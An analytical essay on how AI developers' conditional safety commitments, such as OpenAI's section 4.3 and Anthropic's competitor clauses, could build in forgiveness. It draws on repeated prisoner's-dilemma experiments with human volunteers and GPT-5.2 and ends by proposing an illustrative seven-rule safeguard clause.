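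A developer that does face a Deadlock has to change the payoffs, because no wording of its clause will help. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize, so that cutting safeguards is less profitable. In the example where a cut saves 2 and captures business worth 1, expected damages of 3 for each cut would cancel the gain, even for a rival that saw no danger.

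Customers can also punish a careless developer without endangering anyone. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who rely on media reports to decide whether to adopt a developer's product. The threat of losing those users can make safe development profitable, but not if the reports are too unreliable, or if either the reports or the safety measures cost too much.

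## How people and language models forgive in noisy games

The calculations so far describe players who know the payoffs and respond to them correctly. To see how people behave, economists have paid volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and deliberately introduced errors into some moves. The volunteers were fairly patient with a first defection, and more patient when they knew it might be an error.

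Economists who run these experiments distinguish leniency, which means continuing to cooperate for a while after the other side defects, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, whereas a player who overlooks two defections and then defects for the rest of the game is lenient but not forgiving. The forgiveness rate q doesn't separate the two, because a generous tit-for-tat player treats the tenth recorded cut the same as the first.

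### Errors in acting

In the main experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*) recruited 384 people at Harvard. Each person played about ten games with different partners. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In most treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, which corresponds to an unintended lapse. Participants learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the other player's final move.

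The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. At the highest ratio, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran the game with one error in sixteen moves and with none. They measured leniency as the share of players who still cooperated immediately after the first defection in a game, and forgiveness as the share who went back to cooperating in the round after they had retaliated.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Overall cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness | Deterrence limit |
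|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% | No deterrence |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 24% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 39% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 62% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 71% |

Leniency at the lowest ratio is given as 17% in the paper's text and 29% in a table. The last column comes from applying the earlier formula to the experiment's conditions, not from the experiment itself, with 1 − 2ε in place of 1 − α − β, where ε is the error rate.

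Errors made people much more lenient. Participants overlooked 42% of first defections when there were no errors and 77% when one move in sixteen was an error. Many wrote afterwards that they had given the other player the benefit of the doubt. When errors were twice as common, both leniency and forgiveness fell somewhat, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues. In the standard model, more noise leaves less room to forgive safely, which may explain the drop. But the drop is clear only in the researchers' estimates of which strategies people used, and in the direct counts above it could be chance.

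Leniency jumped when the benefit of cooperating rose from 1.5 to 2 times the cost and then stayed level, while forgiveness rose only between 2 and 2.5. At a ratio of 2, an estimated 28% of participants cooperated until three rounds in a row contained a defection, and then defected for good. Another 18% did the same after two such rounds. A rival that overlooks a first lapse may therefore still stop cooperating for good after a third. At a ratio of 4, the most common cooperative strategy was tit-for-two-tats, at 20%.

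At a ratio of 2, participants overlooked 63% of first defections, although a generous tit-for-tat player could safely forgive only 24%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most participants became stricter after a second or third defection. Even so, overlooking first defections left participants open to exploitation. In Fudenberg and colleagues' simulations, the best cooperative strategy in use earned 5.3% less than one that defected in the first round and then played leniently. At a ratio of 4, where a generous tit-for-tat player can safely forgive much more, the difference was only 0.2%. Hardly anyone seems to have tried these exploitative strategies.

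A more common mistake was to defect all the time. At a ratio of 4, this earned about 29% less than tit-for-two-tats, yet an estimated 23% of participants did it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these people never learned they could earn more by cooperating, because someone who never cooperates doesn't see how others respond to cooperation. A safeguard clause that would deter a rival who calculates correctly might not deter one who makes this mistake.

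Few participants seem to have forgiven at random, the way generous tit-for-tat does. When Fudenberg and colleagues included random strategies in their estimates, most of the leniency still came from people who looked back more than one round.

### Little sign of win-stay lose-shift

Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence that human players used win-stay lose-shift, even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, where if two players had both used it, neither would have gained by switching to another strategy. Against the strategies people did use, it would have earned about 15% less than tit-for-two-tats.

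An older study reached a different conclusion. In 1996, the biologists Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski compared how well Pavlov (win-stay lose-shift) and generous tit-for-tat explained human play in simultaneous and alternating games. They noted that people rarely resumed cooperation after defecting against a cooperator, and took this as a sign of Pavlov. Fudenberg and colleagues object that the same people rarely cooperated after both sides had defected, although a Pavlov player would have. They think some unforgiving strategy fits the data better. The 1996 games also had no deliberate errors, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to mistakes.

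### Errors in seeing

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) studied false alarms and missed cuts with 206 people at New York University. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9, and the benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost.

Players in one group saw exactly what the other player did. In a second group, under public monitoring, players saw a signal of the other player's move that was wrong 10% of the time, and also saw the signal the other player received about them. This resembles two developers who can read each other's records. In the third group, under private monitoring, players saw only the signal they received about the other player, like developers who don't know what their rival believes. Payoffs depended on the signal instead of the true move, so players couldn't detect a false alarm from their earnings.

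| What players saw | Overall cooperation | Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a defection | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true move | 46% | 41% | 33% | 46% |
| Both noisy signals | 58% | 55% | 48% | 53% |
| Own noisy signal only | 46% | 47% | 51% | 45% |

Participants under private monitoring, where each player sees only their own noisy signal of the other's move, cooperated as often as those who saw the true moves. Theorists had expected cooperation to be very difficult in this setting, because the known ways of sustaining it require complicated random strategies. Cooperation was highest when both players could see both signals, but the difference from private monitoring could be due to chance, as could the differences in forgiving strategies.

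About a fifth of the participants under private monitoring seem to have kept a tally. It starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal, falls by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the tally is negative. A player using this rule therefore keeps cooperating after two bad signals in a row from a partner with a long good record, but defects immediately after a bad signal in the first round. Nobody who saw the true moves appears to have used it.

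People also responded less strongly to signals when there was noise, although deterring defection would have required a stronger response. In the standard model, a player who responds only to the last signal can deter defection by being about 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one when signals are perfect, and about 37 points when 10% are wrong. Participants averaged a difference of 35 points with perfect information, 25 under public monitoring and 30 under private monitoring. These averages are a rough guide, since many people responded to more than the last signal, and in the second round alone the group with perfect information responded least.

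### Excuses and conversations

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether people can repair mistakes by explaining them. Their 312 participants at the University of Nottingham played the Harvard game with an error rate of one in eight moves. In half of the sessions, each player also had to send one of two messages every round to say which move they had chosen. Messages always arrived as sent, but players could lie in them.

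When the benefit was twice the cost, messages raised overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. When it was 1.5 times the cost, cooperation fell from 25% to 21% with messages, which could be chance. Messages therefore seem to help only when people already have a reason to cooperate.

Most messages were true, but only 24% of the defections that came with a claim of good intentions were real accidents at the higher ratio, and only 8% were at the lower ratio. People still gave these excuses some weight. If the partner had cooperated in the previous round and said so, 52% of participants at the higher ratio cooperated again after a defection with an excuse, compared with 29% after an admitted defection. When the partner made the same excuse twice in a row, only 16% cooperated.

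When the returns to cooperation were low, the most profitable strategy that Arechar and colleagues identified was to defect every time and claim to have cooperated. When the returns were higher, people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned more on average than everyone else. A company that lies about a lapse also risks exposure by employees or a court, so its excuses may be more reliable than the players' claims. But a developer that hears the same explanation from a rival twice has good reason to doubt it.

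Some participants behaved contritely even when they could not send messages. At the higher ratio, an estimated 33% played a strategy that Arechar and colleagues call apologetic tit-for-tat, which closely resembles contrite tit-for-tat. This is some evidence that ordinary people understand contrite play without instruction.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let some participants talk freely. Their 458 participants at the University of Konstanz played games that continued with probability 0.8 after each round. The information conditions followed those of Aoyagi and colleagues, again with 10% of signals wrong. Some pairs couldn't communicate, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and others could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round.

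A single chat raised cooperation by 39 percentage points under public monitoring and 44 under private monitoring, but cooperation then fell by 31 and 35 points, respectively, over eleven rounds. With a chat before every round, it fell by only 8 points under public monitoring and by less than 1 point under private monitoring. The table shows how often people cooperated after two kinds of bad news in the last three games.

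| Noisy signals | What had just happened | No chat | One chat | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Cooperated, saw a defection | 43% | 68% | 79% |
| Public | Defected, saw a defection | 8% | 14% | 34% |
| Private | Cooperated, saw a defection | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| Private | Defected, saw a defection | 4% | 7% | 37% |

One conversation made people more lenient, but they seldom resumed cooperation after mutual defection unless they could keep talking. Under private monitoring, many participants truthfully told their partners which signals they had received. This gave them a shared record, which is necessary for contrition to work but is otherwise missing after a false alarm. For AI developers, the equivalent would be telling a rival about a suspected cut in its safeguards before responding to it.

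### Language models

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a version of the Konstanz game, most against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. Participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when there was no chat, 84% when there was one chat before the game, and 85% when there was a chat before every round. Those with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less under the same rules, though in the last three games that difference could be due to chance.

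GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat described its play best in every treatment, but GPT-5.2 retaliated for longer after a defection than people did. Anwar and Georgalos link this to earlier work by Akata and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to be unforgiving after a single defection and that its play did not depend on how likely the game was to continue. Anwar and Georgalos also describe an experiment in which two GPT-3.5 players cooperated at high rates, mostly through unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat. The size of the reward and the length of the game had little effect on how those two players behaved.

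Every signal in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment was accurate, so these results don't show how GPT-5.2 would forgive a mistake. If its habits carried over to a noisy game, one false alarm could start a long run of retaliation. Repeated conversation might then matter more than it did here. Anwar and Georgalos think a single chat was enough because the model was so predictable that there was little for further talk to fix. Other models may behave differently, since those in the AI-race experiment varied widely in how much they responded to an opponent's last move.

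The human players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish in only about half of the cases in which their partner defected. A developer that applied its safeguard clause as loosely would forgive about half of its rivals' defections, regardless of the clause's wording.

### From volunteers to companies

In the Harvard experiment, a defection saved a player about 7 cents, and the average decision took 1.3 seconds. An AI developer may spend months on the equivalent decision, consulting its board and lawyers, with billions of dollars at stake. The company could be more lenient than a volunteer if its lawyers insist on proof, or less lenient if its executives fear losing a race. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and they don't include any harm to the public.

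Eight rounds may be close to the number of major releases over which two developers respond to each other, so the length of the games matters less than the volunteers' chance to practice. Volunteers played many games and could learn from the early ones, whereas developers get only one. Volunteers also knew the error rate and the chance of another round, which developers don't know.

The exact percentages don't transfer reliably even between universities. With the same payoffs and error rate and no messages, people cooperated 49% of the time at Harvard and 33% at Nottingham. Arechar and colleagues suspect the difference came from the participants or the particular lengths of the games. However, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2016 repeat of the Harvard experiment as successful. The finding that people become more lenient when they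 know about errors has more support, since the Harvard and New York experiments both point to it with different kinds of error. A drafter could reasonably rely on that tendency, but not on a figure such as 66%.

Real companies in cartels face a similar problem, because each member has to judge from unreliable signs whether the others are secretly undercutting the agreement. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a history of a sugar-refining cartel whose members met every week, partly to interpret their agreement and partly to determine whether anyone had cheated. Aoyagi and colleagues describe research on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share sales figures and used sales to each other to transfer profits. These companies evidently didn't rely on silent retaliation alone, but they are a selective sample, since most cartels avoid leaving records that a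 court could use. Their purpose was also illegal, and competition law would limit how much of their practice AI developers could copy.

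## Writing forgiveness into a clause

A developer that publishes a safeguard clause sets how forgiving it will be, even if it doesn't intend to. Its forgiveness depends mostly on how much evidence it requires before it acts and on what ends its response. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states a forgiveness rate or how many safeguard cuts it would overlook, so a rival has to infer their tolerance from the wording.

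### What each developer does when in doubt

Three of OpenAI's rules favor protection when the facts are in doubt. If OpenAI is unsure whether a rival has cut its safeguards, it keeps its own, because section 4.3 of its framework applies only once it can "rigorously confirm" the cut. It needs less evidence to question its own safeguards, which it promises in the same framework to review on "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working. OpenAI wrote that since August it has also expected its teams to pause any activity that its monitoring flags as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

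Under section 4.3, OpenAI therefore forgives everything it can't prove, and it might forgive some of what it can. The section has no rule for restoring safeguards, so its weak point is what happens after a mistake. The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer could be read as an implicit rule, since OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards again if the rival restored its own. But after a false alarm the rival has nothing to restore, so OpenAI would see no reason to change course until it discovered its own error.

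Suppose OpenAI watched five rivals, wrongly confirmed a safeguard cut at 1% of their releases, and used its permission to lower its own safeguards every time. By the time each rival had made ten releases, OpenAI would have had about a 40% chance of lowering its safeguards at least once for no reason, and it would have had no duty to check again. OpenAI could review each relaxed safeguard the way it reviewed workloads after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused the affected work and examined each workload individually before letting it resume.

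Anthropic also requires strong evidence, but with the opposite effect. Its two stronger commitments bind it only once it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about all its relevant competitors, so a careful rival that can't prove it is careful counts the same as a careless one. If Anthropic had four careful competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

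Anthropic's commitment for the case where it leads is also easier to leave than to enter. It requires clear evidence about competitors to take effect, but lasts only until Anthropic "no longer believe[s]" that its lead is significant, so a rumour about a rival's progress could be enough to end it.

Two developers could wait forever if each wanted evidence of the other's safeguards before adding its own. This resembles what game theorists call suspicious tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cutting safeguards and then copies the other side. One developer has to move first, and Anthropic has left itself room to do so by writing that it may pause even if none of its scenarios applies. It added that statement in April 2026 and called the revision mostly a clarification.

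These commitments may soon matter. In a 10 November filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects rather than those it has. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Appendix A also covers highly capable models that Anthropic will imminently develop, so whether the commitments bind may now depend mainly on its evidence about competitors.

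On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The stated purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, so the pause looks more like a first move than a response to anyone.

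### The race-to-the-bottom objection

Critics see such clauses as permission to do less. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Those who warned of a race to the bottom included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

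OpenAI's answer is in the conditions of section 4.3, chiefly its promise to stay more protective than the other developer. That promise is relative, so if the rival keeps lowering its safeguards, the minimum protection OpenAI has promised falls too. The only absolute limit is that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI seems to assess each adjustment separately, and small increases can add up. Ten adjustments that each raised the risk by 2% would raise it by 22% in total.

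*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the requirements for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell what OpenAI requires of itself, they also can't tell whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable," so OpenAI gets to decide.

The debate over version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026, centers on a promise the company dropped. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The obvious objection is that a promise to pause unilaterally matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. GovAI also notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation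 for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so a weaker company policy could change what lawmakers consider normal.

Besides its argument about collective action, Anthropic replies that conditional commitments "may help avoid an inadvertent 'race to the bottom'" if other developers also invest in showing that they are careful. Its chief executive makes a broader case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

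In the donation game, this lowers the cost of keeping safeguards instead of raising the penalty for cutting them. With b = 3, δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, reducing c from 1 to 0.7 would raise the deterrence limit from 53% to 67%. Such rewards also endanger nobody. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he acknowledges that although the method works best for the leading company, a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

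Both companies can point to occasions when they held back without being forced to. Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that Amodei's examples include holding Mythos back for four months. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026). These pauses are evidence that the companies will accept some disadvantage for safety, but weaker evidence of what either would do after a rival had openly dropped its safeguards, which is the situation the critics have in mind.

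### An illustrative clause

A clause can meet part of the objection if it limits how far safeguards fall and makes them return. Suppose a developer published these rules:

1. We will respond to a rival's cut only if an independent assessor confirms it. The rival will see the evidence first and have 30 days to answer it.
2. At our next major release, we will reduce the same kind of safeguard by three-quarters as much as the rival did.
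3. If the rival reports its lapse before anyone else does, and restores its safeguards, we will reduce ours by only half as much as it did. We will not ask whether the lapse was an accident.
4. A reduction lasts for one release. Our safeguards then return in full unless the assessor has confirmed another cut.
5. If the assessor withdraws a finding, we will restore our safeguards at once and leave one reduction by the rival, of up to the same size, unanswered. We will do the same after a lapse of our own.
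6. Some safeguards, including the security of our models' weights, will stay in place whatever a rival does.
7. We will apply these rules every time, and an outside reviewer will check each year that we have.

Under the clause, a developer forgives every unconfirmed suspicion and a quarter of each confirmed cut, however many there are. On average, this equals forgiving one confirmed cut in four at random.

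The figures below come from the donation game, again with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%. They assume that costs and benefits are proportional to the size of a reduction.

| Case | Clause-holder's next release | Result for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Reduced by three-quarters, unless the rival clears itself | Loses 2.03 |
| Admitted lapse | Reduced by half | Loses 1.35, compared with 1.62 on average if it stays silent |
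| One deliberate cut | Reduced by three-quarters if the assessor confirms the cut | Saves 1 and loses 1.60 on average |
| Repeated cuts | Reduced by three-quarters after each confirmed cut | Saves 1 and loses 1.60 on average each time |

After a false alarm, the 30 days give the rival a chance to correct the record before anything happens. If that fails, the damage depends on whose record the two developers use. If the rival has the same clause and accepts the assessor's finding as the official history, even though it knows the finding is wrong, it does not answer the reduction with a cut of its own, and the whole episode amounts to three-quarters of one cut. It has as much reason to hold back as a guilty developer would, because a cut in return would gain it 1 and lose it 1.60 on average.

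If the rival relies on its own knowledge instead, it answers with a smaller reduction, the clause-holder answers that, and the reductions add up to three full cuts. If the assessor withdraws the finding after the first reduction, rule 5 stops the exchange at about 1.3 full cuts. A common record can thus prevent a feud even when it is mistaken.

The rival gains 0.27 by admitting its lapse, a small reward given the lawsuits that an admission may bring. Responding with a 40% cut in safeguards instead of a 50% cut would double the reward to 0.54. But a developer that cut its safeguards on purpose and then confessed would lose only 1.08 after saving 1, so a small error in estimating b or c could make deliberate cuts worthwhile. Better detection would be a safer way to encourage honesty.

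A rival does worse by making one deliberate cut as long as the assessor confirms just over half of real cuts. At δ = 0.9, the response still deters the cut if it comes five releases later, but at δ = 0.7 it has to come at the next release. In that case, the clause could fail to deter the cut if the 30 days allowed for an answer delayed the response past that release.

A rival that repeatedly cuts its safeguards loses more from each further cut than it saves, so deterrence doesn't require harsher treatment of repeat offenders. But if the rival kept cutting anyway, the clause-holder would release models with its own safeguards 60% weaker on average for as long as the rival continued. It might prefer to stop after three responses, restore its safeguards and turn to regulators and customers. However, a rival that foresaw this could cut forever, save 10 in total and lose at most about 5.5. A developer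 that wants such a stopping point therefore needs another penalty to replace the response.

### What the models can't decide

The models support a clause that keeps the response well inside the deterrence limit and has an automatic return after one release, which is long enough with these payoffs. They also support answering admitted lapses with at least 37% of the full response, and using a common record rather than two private ones.

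It takes judgement to decide which safeguards are comparable, who should assess them, and how long a rival needs to answer an accusation. The values of b, c and δ, on which the arithmetic depends, are also matters of judgement. Competition law might also require the assessor, rather than the clause-holder, to contact the rival.

Rule 6 is a moral judgement, but the model shows how much it weakens deterrence. The clause-holder can't reduce exempt safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. If those safeguards account for more than about 37% of what the rival gains from the clause-holder's care, reducing the others no longer deters the rival. Many people would exempt far more than that, since the measures that matter most to a rival are probably also those that protect the public. A developer that would do the same should stop using the threat of reduced safeguards to deter rivals and treat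 the clause as a limit on its own reactions.

### Publishing the tolerance

Honest rivals benefit from knowing how much a clause-holder forgives. They can see that one misreading won't lead to lasting retaliation, and in a coordination game that knowledge may keep them from cutting safeguards first. The usual worry is that dishonest rivals will learn how much they can get away with.

That worry is justified for a count, since a rival that knows the count knows how many cuts it can safely make, but it is mostly unjustified for a partial response. If the clause-holder publishes that it will answer every confirmed cut with a cut three-quarters as large, the rival learns only that every cut would leave it worse off.

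Discretion makes the threat harder to read. Under section 4.3, OpenAI "could" adjust, so a rival that cuts its safeguards and sees no response can't tell whether OpenAI forgave the cut, missed it, or decided that responding would be too dangerous. If a rival weighs its average gains and losses, an uncertain forgiveness rate deters it no better than a known rate equal to its best guess. Rivals also guess differently, and the one that expects the most forgiveness is the most likely to cut. Suppose five rivals independently guess a forgiveness rate anywhere between 0 and 75%, and deterrence fails above 53%. Their average guess is below that limit, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of them guesses above it.

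Discretion does help when circumstances change. If a commercial breakthrough came within reach and the rival stood to save 2 instead of 1 by cutting, a three-quarters response would no longer deter it, but a full response just would. A developer could keep the option of a full response by publishing the most it will forgive instead of an exact rate. Honest rivals would then be less sure how severe the response to a false alarm could be, so the clause should also state that no response will exceed the original cut or last longer than one release.

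Publishing the rule has little effect if the developer doesn't follow it. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, people carried out only about half of the punishments they threatened. A clause-holder that did the same would reduce the rival's expected loss from 1.60 to 0.80, which is less than the rival saves. That is why rule 7 includes a yearly check. Anthropic already plans to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and that review could also cover its commitments about competitors.

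On balance, a developer should publish the size of its response, the reward for an admission and the date its safeguards return. It should keep the assessor's test questions and methods private, as Gray Swan does with its own, because a rival that knew exactly which safeguards the assessor examines could cut the others.
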